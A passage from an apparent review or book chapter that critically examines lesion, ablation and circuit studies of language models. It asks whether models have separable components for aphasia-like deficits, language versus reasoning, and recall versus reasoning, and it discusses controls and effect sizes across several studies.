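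*From Action to Cognition* defends lesion studies as a way to find functional parts rather than locations, but they can do this only if the tasks separate those functions. In Jonas and Kording's study of a chip, the task was starting a video game, which uses many of the chip's functions at once. They thought lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation.

### When the search guarantees the loss

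*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* describes a fictional neuropsychologist who collects a hundred computers damaged by hammer blows and keeps the few that have a specific problem with the display. In these, the damage overlaps at the video card. She is right that the display needs the card, but because she kept only the computers with a specific problem, she can't learn from them how often damage is so specific.

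Researchers can automatically select which parts of a model to ablate by the deficit each removal causes. For example, they can rank every attention head by how much its removal harms arithmetic, remove the top 20, and report that arithmetic suffered. That loss is expected, because they chose the heads for that effect. They might still learn something by testing whether the loss extends to new arithmetic questions, whether other tasks are unaffected, and whether removing other heads does as much harm.

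Removing twenty random heads may do little damage, so in a comparison with them the chosen heads could look special only because they matter more in general. For a stricter control, Gong and colleagues took 5,000 random sets of three heads and picked the 16 that best matched the real set in depth and in the damage they caused when removed. Removing these sets did not reveal the backups, since the ranking score averaged 0.40 and guessing would give 0.5. The backups were therefore a response to the loss of particular heads, not to damage in general.

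### A search for aphasia

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) shows why these controls matter. Aphasia is a loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often leave out small words, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little. The researchers looked for attention heads whose removal would make a model's output resemble either kind of speech.

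They first trained a classifier on transcripts of people telling the story of Cinderella or explaining how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. It learned to distinguish types of aphasia from ordinary speech and from the garbled text that broken models often produce. The search then had three steps:

1. Remove each head alone, and rank the heads by how strongly the classifier detects the target type in the model's answer.
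2. Remove heads together in that order until the classifier gives the target a probability above 0.5.
3. Restore any heads that the result does not need.

The search succeeded in 38 of the 42 combinations of seven models, two stories and three targets (Broca's, Wernicke's or any aphasia). With 101 of its 1,600 heads ablated, one model could produce a statement that it knew Cinderella, but its version of the story was "to tell a tale of Ct.. to tell me."

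The success rate shows that the search works. It is poor evidence that the models have components for particular language functions, because the researchers kept removing heads until the classifier gave the result they wanted. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90 per cent of the damaged models' answers, so the resemblance was not just a quirk of the classifier. But the experts judged answers that the search had already selected.

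New prompts were a much better test, because if a lesion had removed a component for grammar, we would expect ungrammatical speech on other topics too. On these prompts the specific effect almost disappeared, and the Broca and Wernicke lesions produced their target type in only 1 of 184 answers. Across all the successful lesions, models were still broadly impaired. They typically got 4 of 15 short questions about comprehension and repetition right, compared with 8.5 before. On an exam covering general facts and world history, the typical probability of a correct answer fell to about 40 per cent of its former level.

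The two types of lesion also overlapped heavily. For the same model and story, they typically shared 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion, and the total overlap was three times what chance would produce. Two abilities can share many components and still differ in others, so overlap alone would not rule out separate components. The ranking of individual heads is stronger evidence, because if removing a head made speech more Broca-like, it usually made speech more Wernicke-like too, with a typical correlation of 0.93. Much of the ranking may therefore have measured how far an answer had drifted from normal speech.

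The researchers also tried steering, which leaves the model intact. They measured the average difference between a model's activity when it read patients' transcripts and when it read other people's, then added that difference to its activity as it wrote. On new prompts, the classifier detected the intended type in 67 of 153 answers from steered models, compared with 1 of 139 from lesioned versions of the same models. The models evidently contained information about how patients speak. But an intact model could use that information to imitate aphasia, as an actor can, without losing any part needed for normal speech.

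### Do damaged models fail like patients?

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) found that a damaged model could reproduce the errors of nearly every patient they studied. But Roll and colleagues (2026) found that damaged models failed quite differently from patients.

Yang and colleagues compared a picture-naming model with 278 people with aphasia. They sorted the responses into seven categories, including correct, related in meaning ("moth" for "butterfly") and similar in sound ("buttercup"). They damaged the model by adding noise to one layer at a time, using 4,000 settings and repeating each 50 times. For 97.8 per cent of patients, at least one damaged model came close to the patient's totals in at least six of the seven categories.

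With 200,000 attempts, some of these matches were bound to be luck. As a control, the researchers randomly shuffled the totals for each category, which destroyed any relation between the categories. With only five attempts per patient, the damaged models matched 35 per cent of patients in at least six categories, and the shuffled profiles matched 26 per cent. The damaged models' advantage is real but far smaller than the headline figure suggests, and it disappeared when a match required only five categories.

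Damaging only the units most involved in naming produced matches about as good as damaging units throughout the layer. This result weakens any claim that the matches come from specialised language units.

Roll and colleagues damaged seven kinds of weights at different depths and severities in five models, without searching for a match to each patient. They then used another language model to score the output for symptoms of aphasia. Every symptom appeared in the models' texts, but in very different proportions from the human texts, which came from patients and comparison speakers. Unclear meaning appeared in 45 per cent of the human texts and 14 per cent of the models' texts, while repetitive loops appeared in 11 per cent of the human texts and 43 per cent of the models'. In a smaller sample scored by experts, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, compared with none of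 255 model texts. The loops occur partly because the models always chose the most probable token, but the difference in unclear meaning is harder to dismiss.

These results are compatible, because a few lesions among thousands can resemble a patient even if most do not. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) had earlier reported a resemblance to particular types of aphasia, and Roll and colleagues also found some resemblance when they selected for it. But their unselected lesions are better evidence about how the models are organised, because nobody chose them for resembling human patients.

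*Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, a 2026 follow-up by Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, tested a prediction that could fail even after a search had matched the totals. The model does not assemble words from sounds, so its difficulties should resemble patients' when the problem is meaning but not when it is sound. The researchers compared which pictures caused each kind of error in 88 patients and in the damaged model. In six of eight categories, the same pictures tended to cause trouble for both, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. They found no significant correlation in the two categories where they had predicted none, which were words that merely sounded like the target and invented words unlike it.

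This is the strongest evidence of a resemblance, because the prediction could easily have failed. But patients and models need not have the same components to show this resemblance. Unfamiliar objects may simply be harder for both to name, just as damaged models tend to lose the capitals of rarely mentioned countries first.

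## Do language and kinds of reasoning use different parts of a model?

In people, language and reasoning can fail separately. People with global aphasia lose nearly all their ability to speak and understand speech, yet some can still play chess, do arithmetic, reason about cause and effect and cope with complicated social situations. People with semantic dementia show roughly the opposite pattern. They can still speak but lose knowledge of the world, such as what color pumpkins usually are, and they fail tests of this knowledge even when the tests use pictures.

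*Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) uses such cases to distinguish two kinds of linguistic skill. Formal linguistic competence means getting the form of a language right, for example saying "The dogs in my bedroom are asleep" rather than "is asleep". Functional linguistic competence means using language to do things in the world, which also requires abilities that are not specific to language, such as doing mathematics, knowing facts, following a story and working out what other people think.

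Brain scans support the distinction. A network of areas in the frontal and temporal lobes, usually on the left, responds when people read, hear or produce sentences, but not when they do sums, read computer code or think about someone else's beliefs. Logic and mathematics instead engage the multiple demand network, and thinking about other minds engages the theory of mind network.

Mahowald and colleagues observed that language models had nearly mastered the form of English while their reasoning remained patchy. They suggested that, to use language as people do, a model might need, or at least benefit from, separate mechanisms for linguistic form and reasoning. Developers could build this separation in, or it could emerge during training. The researchers accepted that a system without it could in principle behave the same way.

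The gap in scores was weak evidence about how models are organised. It was a single dissociation, and grammar may have been easier to learn because training text gives far more practice in it than in long multiplication. Models have since become much better at reasoning, but that improvement doesn't show whether language and reasoning use separate mechanisms. Researchers have to look inside the models to find out.

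### Looking for a language network

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, adapted the procedure neuroscientists use to find the language areas in a person's brain. People in a scanner read sentences and lists of made-up words, and the areas that respond more to the sentences count as language areas. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave 18 language models 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words. They treated each number a layer passes on for a token as a unit, and ranked the units by how much more strongly they responded to the sentences than to the lists. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token has 131,072 such units.

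Researchers disabled the top-ranked language units in ten models. Disabling the top 0.125 per cent of units greatly lowered scores on tests of grammar and language understanding, while disabling the same number at random had little effect. They also disabled 1 per cent of units and asked the models to continue "The quick brown fox". Models with random damage still wrote about jumping over a lazy animal, but models without their language units wrote gibberish.

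The same approach gave mixed results for reasoning. The researchers looked for units for demanding mental work by contrasting hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic, and for units for social reasoning by contrasting stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs. Disabling the top 1 per cent of units had the expected effect on mathematical problems in only three of ten models, and on questions about what characters believe in four of ten. The social contrast used only ten stories of each kind, so the search may have missed units that exist in the other models.

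The language result is not a dissociation, because AlKhamissi and colleagues did not show that any other ability survived. They acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot understand questions, and so cannot do any task posed in words. Someone with global aphasia can work on a sum written in digits, but a language model receives everything as text.

The gibberish may also have a less interesting explanation. In an earlier version of *Are Formal and Functional Linguistic Mechanisms Dissociated in Language Models?* (2026), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle argue that the search may have picked out a few outlier units, whose values can be 20 times as large as others in the same layer. Any search for large differences in activity is prone to find such units, and setting them to zero could severely damage a model whatever they normally do. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) shows that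 such damage can be general. Masking as few as three neurons severely impaired models with billions of weights, and in three models with 70 billion weights, masking the critical neurons ruined performance on all seven tests.

Random damage is a poor control for this problem, because a random 1 per cent of units would include at least one of three particular outliers only about 3 per cent of the time. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that the units they identified responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences, and that damaging these units harmed performance on some language tests much more than on others. These findings make it less likely that outliers are the whole explanation, but it would be far more convincing if the damaged models could still pass some other test.

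### Comparing whole circuits

Hanna and colleagues looked for each task's circuit, the small part of a model that can do the task nearly as well as the whole. For example, "The keys on the cabinet" should continue with "are". The researchers keep the activity that flows along the connections in a proposed circuit, and replace all other activity with activity from "The key on the cabinet", which should continue with "is". If the model still prefers "are", the circuit is enough for the task. They measure how nearly it is enough like this:

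faithfulness = (score with only the circuit kept − score with nothing kept) ÷ (intact score − score with nothing kept)

Suppose the intact model gives "are" 80 percentage points more probability than "is", and the model with nothing kept gives "are" 60 points less. If keeping only the circuit brings the difference back to 59 points in favor of "are", the circuit's faithfulness is (59 + 60) ÷ (80 + 60) = 0.85. For each task, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit that reached 0.85.

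They did this in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Five tasks tested formal competence, such as making verbs agree or forming the plural of an invented word. Five others tested functional competence, such as recalling capital cities, remembering which box holds an apple, or completing the sentence about Mary and John that researchers use to study backup heads. On average, the circuits contained between 0.4 and 4.8 per cent of a model's connections.

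If models had a single language network, the circuits for formal tasks should share many connections. The overlap score is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 connections with 20 in common would score 20 ÷ 180, or 0.11. The median score was 0.15 for pairs of formal tasks, 0.11 for pairs of functional tasks, and 0.11 for mixed pairs. Only near-duplicate tasks scored much higher, such as naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country, which scored 0.43.

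Most circuits were therefore largely distinct, whether their tasks were formal or functional. The functional circuits also did not simply contain the formal ones. Hanna and colleagues also tested sums such as "25 + 3 =" and a task that only required repeating a random token. Neither involves grammar, and their circuits' overlap with the formal ones was similarly low, at 0.09 on average. Many of the connections that all the circuits shared linked layers of neurons throughout the depth of the model.

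A second comparison gave the hypothesis more support. The researchers ran each circuit on the other tasks and measured its faithfulness. The median was 0.11 for a formal circuit on another formal task and 0.14 for a functional circuit on another functional task, but only 0.01 and 0.05 for circuits run on tasks of the other type. An automatic grouping of these results put all five formal tasks in one group, separate from the functional tasks. The separation was clearer when the researchers built circuits from larger parts, such as whole heads, or from single numbers in the parts' outputs, though those circuits typically took up a quarter of the model or more.

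Hanna and colleagues suggest that formal tasks share a pool of mechanisms, and that different combinations of them can do the same job. This would explain how two circuits can share few connections and still be somewhat interchangeable, and it fits the finding that backup heads take over when the main ones fail. They add that such redundancy is evidence against modules, if a module has to be both necessary and sufficient for its task. But the evidence for a shared pool is modest, because the median of 0.11 means that the circuit for one formal task typically restored only about a tenth of the model's performance on another.

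### Language and arithmetic in a model's activity

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, asked whether language and arithmetic produce different patterns of activity. They trained an activation probe, a small classifier that reads information from a model's internal activity, to tell ordinary text from simple equations. Some equations were written in words, such as "three times one minus two equals?", and some texts asked for a number, such as the atomic number of hydrogen, so the classifier could not succeed just by spotting digits.

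The classifier was right on every held-out example, at every layer after the raw token codes. But classifiers were equally accurate at telling equations written in digits from equations written in words, which presumably need the same arithmetic. Perfect separation is therefore very easy to achieve. It also does not require different parts of the model, just as a screen can use the same pixels to show pictures of cats and cars that are easy to tell apart.

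Word problems make the result even harder to interpret. A question about how many bolts of fibre a robe needs requires both reading and arithmetic, but the classifier always labelled such questions as language. Kisako and colleagues infer that models may represent arithmetic differently in different task formats, instead of using one region for all of it. They also say that an intervention that harms only fluency or only reasoning would provide stronger evidence.

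### Forty-six tasks in six large models

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, carried out that kind of intervention on a large scale. They used six models with 24 to 123 billion weights and 46 tasks in four domains:

- Language (8 tasks), such as choosing between "man" and "men" after "this" or "these".
- Formal reasoning (20 tasks), which here means arithmetic, logic and computer code, and so belongs to functional competence in the earlier sense.
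- Physical reasoning (9 tasks), such as whether a rubber duck floats.
- Social reasoning (9 tasks), such as how Ali feels after winning a competition.

Every problem had an alternative version with a different answer, such as Ali losing the competition. The researchers used attribution patching, which quickly estimates the effect of swapping a neuron's activity, to find the neurons that most helped the model give the right answer to each version. For each task they kept the top 0.1 per cent, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

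On average, two tasks in the same domain shared 12.9 per cent of their top neurons, compared with 3.0 per cent for two tasks in different domains. These are percentages of all the neurons on either task's list. A grouping procedure that was given no information about the domains largely recovered them, with an agreement of 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The researchers then tested whether one task's neurons mattered for another. For example, they could take the top neurons for buoyancy and ask the model what happens to a glass lampshade that falls on a tile floor. They would then replace those neurons' activity with what it would have been if the question had been about a ball. If the neurons also carry information about what breaks and what bounces, the model should make more mistakes. The researchers never scored a lesion on the task they had used to choose its neurons,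 so the way they chose the neurons did not guarantee more mistakes.

Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain, and by 2.5 points when they did not. The difference appeared in all six models, but it varied a good deal between domains:

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss from the domain's own neurons | Loss its neurons cause elsewhere | Loss from other domains' neurons |
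|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The losses are in percentage points. The 25.9 average is weighted heavily toward formal reasoning, which has the most tasks and so accounts for 380 of the 580 same-domain comparisons. Giving each domain equal weight would reduce the average to about 19. Social reasoning lost only 7.9 points, and its differences from the other domains were not statistically significant in either direction (p = 0.074 and 0.146).

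Han and colleagues also illustrate the damage with a longer answer, in which one model had to explain how a rubber band left for days in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. After they silenced the language neurons, the answer had the physics right but contained grammatical errors. After they silenced the physical reasoning neurons, the answer was grammatical but wrongly stated that the heated band would return more closely to its original length. This is a neat double dissociation, but it is a single illustrative example, and the researchers silenced 5 per cent of neurons to make the effects visible.

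### Could the prompts explain the pattern?

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so a model might group them by subject matter instead of by the kind of reasoning they require. As one check, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which can do most of the language tasks but not the reasoning tasks. It had to get both versions of a problem right, so guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. GPT-2 scored 77 per cent on language and 3 to 9 per cent on the three kinds of reasoning. The reasoning scores were below chance because it usually gave the same answer to both versions.

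In GPT-2, tasks in the same domain still shared about 2.7 times as many neurons as tasks in different domains, but mainly because of the language tasks. Without them, the ratio fell to about 1.6. The paper describes the overall effect in GPT-2 as an order of magnitude weaker than in any large model. This is an exaggeration, because the standardised effect size was 0.37 in GPT-2, over half the 0.68 in the weakest large model.

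This control makes it unlikely that the prompts alone produce the full pattern, but it is weaker evidence that reasoning produces it. GPT-2 barely responded to the differences between the two versions of a problem, so there was little for attribution patching to measure. It also has roughly 200 to 1,000 times fewer weights than the other models. A large model that understood the prompts but failed the problems would be a better comparison.

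Han and colleagues also tried to recover the domains from the prompts alone. Grouping tasks by sentence meaning gave an agreement of 0.39, and simpler word comparisons gave 0.04 to 0.36, all well below the 0.78 from neurons. But sentence meaning accounted for part of the effect. Once the researchers controlled for it, tasks in the same domain overlapped by only 0.14 standard deviations more than other tasks, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 after the simpler adjustments.

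Similar formats could also contribute. Seven of the nine physical tasks open with the same question and two worked examples, and the model must end with a label such as "floats" or "sinks". The researchers also measured each neuron's importance only at the last token before the answer, so some of the top neurons may help choose the answer's words rather than work it out. However, arithmetic tasks shared more neurons with code tasks, some of which have words as answers, than with physical tasks, which counts somewhat against this explanation. A stronger test would use problems from different domains with exactly the same format and answers.

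### Specialised by degree

An overlap of 12.9 per cent is modest. In a model with two million neurons, each task would have 2,000 top neurons, and two tasks in the same domain would share about 460 of them, less than a quarter. Two tasks in different domains would share about 120, whereas two random selections of the same size would share about two. Chance is a low baseline, because some neurons may matter for almost everything, but the domains are clearly not isolated from one another.

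The contrast also shrinks as more neurons are selected. With the top 5 per cent of neurons, overlap was 14.1 per cent within domains and 10.2 per cent across them. Some convergence is inevitable with larger selections, but the ablations showed the same trend. In the one model that Han and colleagues tested at several thresholds, swapping the top 0.1 per cent of neurons lowered accuracy by about 18 points within a domain and 2 points in other domains. Swapping the top 5 per cent lowered it by 43 and nearly 17 points. The most important neurons are therefore fairly specialised, while the many less important ones contribute more to other domains.

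The losses also depend on what replaces the neurons' activity. Activity from the alternative problem pushes the model towards a wrong answer, and the same model lost much less when the researchers used average activity or zero:

| Domain | Activity from the alternative problem | Average activity | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 | 6.2 | 8.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 | 8.0 | 6.2 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
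| Social reasoning | 5.6 | 1.9 | 1.5 |

These are the losses, in percentage points, from ablating a domain's own neurons. Losses in other domains were smaller, at no more than 0.7 points whether the neurons were set to their average activity or to zero, so the specialisation is real. But a model that loses under 2 points of accuracy on social reasoning still has that ability. Either the selected neurons contribute only a little to it, or other neurons can largely compensate for their loss.

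The method also misses some of what tasks have in common. If a neuron does the same thing for both versions of a problem, such as recognising that the text is a question, swapping its activity changes nothing, so the method does not detect it. Brain scans that contrast two conditions have the same limitation. Han and colleagues have therefore found neurons that help to distinguish one answer from another, and two domains could have separate neurons of this kind while sharing most of the processing that leads up to them.

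This helps explain why their language neurons differ so much from those of AlKhamissi and colleagues. A model can read a physics question without the neurons that distinguish "man" from "men", but it may need the units that distinguish sentences from gibberish to read anything at all. The choice of tasks may also explain why Han and colleagues found more overlap within language, relative to the overlap with other tasks, than Hanna and colleagues did. Three of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test agreement after words such as "this" and "these", whereas Hanna and colleagues chose more varied tasks. The two studies also used models of different sizes and counted different parts.

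The evidence best fits specialisation by degree, one of the five meanings of "separable" that a double dissociation might support. Scores on language and reasoning tasks are also separately modifiable to a considerable extent, since disabling one domain's neurons did little harm to the other. But the domains are not in different places in any simple sense, because their neurons lie mostly in the same middle and late layers. The results are also weak evidence about what the neurons compute, and no evidence about whether they are cut off from the rest of the model's information, as Fodor's modules would be. "Modular cognitive architecture" is therefore too strong a description, except perhaps for the division between grammar and everything else.

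Han and colleagues also conclude that this organisation mirrors the human brain. But their assignment of tasks to brain networks was partly a hypothesis, because many of the tasks have never been tested on people in a scanner. The brain's own organisation is also uncertain. Mahowald and colleagues place physical reasoning in the multiple demand network with logic and mathematics, while Han and colleagues assign it to a separate network. Hanna and colleagues cite neuroscientists who reject the division between language and its use, or emphasise the connections between language areas and the rest of the brain.

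Han and colleagues suggest that models develop specialised neurons because specialisation stops different computations, and the learning of different skills, from interfering with one another. This is reasonable, and they are right that a model doesn't need to save energy as a brain does. But models learn from what people write, and people tend to write about sums, physical objects and feelings in different kinds of text, so the resemblance to human cognition may partly come from the training data.

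### Why random damage hides the differences

The order in which tasks fail depends on which neurons the damage hits, as we might expect if models have specialised neurons. Random damage hits every group of neurons almost equally, so these results need not conflict with Wang and Bagci's finding that very different kinds of damage make tasks fail in much the same order.

Suppose a model has two million neurons, including 2,000 that matter most for grammar and 2,000 that matter most for physical reasoning. Silencing 10 per cent of all neurons at random will remove about 200 from each group, nearly always between 170 and 230. Both abilities are therefore damaged about equally, and the more fragile one fails first. A lesion aimed at the grammar neurons can remove all 2,000 of them while silencing only 0.1 per cent of the model. If the two groups overlap as much as the neurons for tasks from different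 domains did on average, the lesion will remove only about 6 per cent of the neurons for physical reasoning.

The formula c = exp(−n h) can describe both situations if each ability has its own amount of damage, h. In this invented example, grammar is robust (n = 0.5) and physical reasoning is fragile (n = 2):

| Lesion | h for grammar | h for physical reasoning | Grammar kept | Physical reasoning kept |
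|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| Aimed at grammar | 2 | 0.1 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Aimed at physical reasoning | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.14 |

Random damage harms physical reasoning more than grammar: if it kept 0.95 of grammar, it would keep about 0.82 of physical reasoning. Only the lesion aimed at grammar reverses this order. The lesion aimed at physical reasoning harms the same ability that random damage harms most, so researchers could recognise it as selective only by comparing it with random damage.

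There is no particular reason to expect compression with Wanda or SparseGPT to single out grammar or physics either, so it is not surprising that it preserves the order too. Wang and Bagci note that when lesions are confined to particular components, the deficits depend on which components are lesioned. Their 16 main tasks also did not test grammar, so those tasks could not have shown the clearest division that Han and colleagues found.

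Differences in how fragile the tasks are don't explain that division well, because Han and colleagues compared the same tasks under different lesions. Scores on the same language tasks fell by 20.4 points when the lesion targeted language neurons and by 0.4 when it targeted neurons from other domains. The same comparison is inconclusive for social reasoning.

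## Do recall, reasoning and report come apart?

When a language model gives a right answer, it may have recalled the answer from training or worked it out. The difference matters because a recalled answer doesn't help with a new problem. It also matters whether the fact a model states is the one it uses in its reasoning. Researchers have looked for interventions that would separate recall, reasoning and report.

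### Sixty questions about recall and reasoning

*Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025) tested the model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions. A typical recall question asked for the capital of France. One kind of reasoning question stated that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. Another kind gave a few Chickasaw sentences with translations, and the model had to work out enough grammar to translate new ones.

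The researchers identified layers, heads and neurons that seemed to prefer one kind of question, then disabled them:

| Parts disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Those that preferred recall | −15% | −2% |
| Those that preferred reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| The same number at random | −2% | −2% |

This has the form of a double dissociation, but a loss of 15 per cent on 30 questions is at most four or five questions. Fartale and colleagues don't mention testing the ablations on new questions, so the parts they chose may be specific to these prompts.

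The differences in activity are even harder to interpret. About 74 per cent of the model's attention heads distinguished the two kinds of question, but the example about Paris and Europe is nearly three times as long as the one about France's capital, and many heads may respond to differences in length. Fartale and colleagues conclude that early layers support recall and later ones reasoning, but the layers that consistently responded more strongly to reasoning were 1, 2 and 18, while those that responded more strongly to recall ranged from 3 to 25. They report the same pattern in three families of models in their abstract, but the experiments they describe used only Qwen.

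### Where arithmetic falls

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed patterns of weights that matter little to most texts, on the theory that a model uses such patterns to store particular passages. They did not choose the patterns by comparing recall with reasoning.

The theory concerns the curvature of the loss. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and its curvature is how sharply it rises when the weights change in a particular way. Suppose each of 1,000 memorised passages depends on its own pattern of weights, which has a curvature of 100 for that passage and zero for the rest. Averaged over all the passages, each pattern has a curvature of only 0.1. A pattern that every passage uses, with a curvature of 1 for each, has an average of 1. Each memorised passage is therefore sensitive to changes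 in the weights, but the pattern it depends on looks unimportant on average.

Merullo and colleagues split the weights of some layers into components and estimated each one's average curvature:

curvature ≈ average squared activity entering the component × average squared gradient at its output

The gradient here is the rate at which the loss changes with the output. In three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, they kept the components with the highest curvature until these made up 60 per cent of the total, and deleted the rest. The edited model kept very different shares of its original scores:

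| Task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with a source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

The collapse in recitation is partly a selection effect, because the researchers used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit. The other differences are more informative. On a trivia test, the score fell from 78.0 to 64.8 per cent when the model had to rely on memory, but only from 76.0 to 72.0 per cent when it could read a relevant Wikipedia article. The subject matter of the questions can't easily explain that difference.

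The edit damaged arithmetic as well as recall. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same working as the original, correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, and then gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Its score on counting objects dropped from 62.4 to 39.6 per cent, while its score on evaluating logical expressions such as "not (True) and False" rose from 76.4 to 81.2. Merullo and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised many sums, or that exact calculation may need precise patterns of weights that few other tasks use. Their results do not distinguish these explanations. Either way, the edit would appear to damage reasoning if researchers tested reasoning with word problems, but not if they used logic puzzles.

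Perhaps the edit simply destroyed whatever was most fragile. Rare facts suffered most, as they did under Wang and Bagci's random damage: accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78 per cent of its original value, while accuracy on countries' largest cities barely changed. But a second edit had a different effect. It switched off individual weights to remove a set of memorised passages, and Merullo and colleagues used it for comparison:

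| Task | Original | Curvature edit | Comparison edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| Sorting words alphabetically | 13.6% | 13.6% | 0.4% |

A single shared weakness cannot easily explain these opposite deficits, so the loss of arithmetic probably depends on what the curvature edit removed. But I would not infer that the model has a component for sorting words, because the comparison edit sometimes made it produce nonsense, such as the word "measure" over and over, and that alone could ruin a sorted list.

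### One-way dependence

The curvature edit removed recitation and spared logic. This could mean that recitation and logic use separate parts of the model, or that recitation needs everything logic needs and something more. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) found evidence of the second possibility in small transformers they trained from scratch.

One model learned to add four-digit numbers. Another learned facts about invented people and answered questions such as "Who does Adam's mentor have a crush on?" It had to identify the mentor, Drew, and then recall that Drew has a crush on Helen. In both tasks, 5 per cent of the training answers were wrong. For example, the addition model saw 3012 + 2473 = 7143 instead of 5485. A model can reproduce these wrong answers only by memorising them. New problems test whether it can work answers out.

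The addition model first learned to add, and gave right answers even to problems whose training answers were wrong. It later memorised the wrong answers, but still computed the right ones without outputting them. When the researchers converted its activity at the third of four layers into a prediction, they got the right first digit about half the time and the memorised one about 10 per cent of the time.

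Two interventions had different effects:

- In the model that answered questions about people, Du and colleagues removed information about the intermediate person, such as Drew. This did most harm to new questions, but it also substantially harmed memorised wrong answers, which in principle do not require Drew at all.
- In the addition model, they replaced the neurons' activity with activity from a version saved before it had memorised the wrong answers. The memorised answers largely disappeared, but the model could still solve new sums.

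This suggests a one-way dependence, in which one ability relies on another but not the reverse. Suppose solving new problems needs only part A, while reproducing memorised answers needs both A and B:

| Part removed | New problems | Memorised answers |
|---|---|---|
| A | Lost | Lost |
| B | Kept | Lost |

Here we should expect only a single dissociation, because nothing can remove the ability to solve new problems while leaving memorised answers intact. The absence of the reverse dissociation is therefore no evidence against B being a component. The theory that K.F. contradicted was also that one ability depends on another but not the reverse. Long-term memory was supposed to depend on short-term memory, which allowed for H.M.'s case but not K.F.'s.

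A single dissociation, with no reverse case, can also occur because one task is more fragile than the other, even if both rely on the same resource. Researchers can test for this by increasing the damage. If both tasks rely on the damaged resource, enough damage will eventually impair the more robust task too. If only memorised answers need B, removing B completely should leave performance on new problems intact.

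The dependence in Du and colleagues' models was only partial. Disabling heads that read the first digits of the two numbers harmed new sums much more than memorised answers. Disabling heads that read the second digits harmed memorised answers about as much as disabling the first-digit heads did, but harmed new sums only mildly, which makes this a relative double dissociation. Du and colleagues' explanation is that the model spreads each memory over many digits and intermediate results, so losing one weakens the memory without destroying it.

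It is also unclear how far the result extends to larger models and ordinary facts. A model that memorises a wrong sum can adapt its existing way of adding, but recalling the capital of France involves no calculation. To tell whether recall depends on reasoning in a large model or the two are separate, researchers would need a lesion that removes reasoning and spares recall. Fartale and colleagues report one, but their study is too small to settle the question.

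### What a model states and what it infers

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *One mechanism for many mental spaces*, looked for a double dissociation between what a model reports and what it reasons with. They changed only part of the information in a layer's activity. A direction is a particular weighted combination of the numbers that a layer passes on for a token, and one or more directions define a subspace. To swap information along one direction, a researcher runs the model on a second prompt, called the donor, and calculates:

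new activity = original activity + (donor's value − original value) × direction

Each value measures how far that prompt's activity extends along the direction.

Steele and colleagues gave a model prompts saying, for example, that a cup was blue in reality and green in a painting, and tried to make it answer with the painting's colour. They first built a direction by hand, using the average difference between the model's activity for paintings and for reality. Adding this direction to the activity changed 48 per cent of answers, but adding random directions of the same size changed between 16 and 58 per cent. Swapping in activity from another prompt along the hand-built direction changed 58.3 per cent, exactly as many as swapping along a random one, because almost any swap carried over some information about the other prompt's colour.

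Steele and colleagues then used Distributed Alignment Search, which adjusts the directions, not the model's weights, until a swap produces the answer the researcher wants. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs*, which uses the same method, describes the usual measure of success as interchange intervention accuracy, the share of cases in which the altered model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. Steele and colleagues changed 88.3 per cent of answers on new prompts with one learned direction and all of them with four.

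For the main test, a prompt gave an object's colour and a rule: blue and green things go to Anna, and red and brown things go to Ben. Earlier hand-built interventions had failed on this kind of task because the prompt repeated the colour nearby, so the model could copy it from the text. Steele and colleagues trained one subspace to change the colour the model stated and another to change the person it chose:

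| Model | Subspace trained to change | Stated colour changed | Chosen person changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Person | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | Colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | Person | 29% | 100% |

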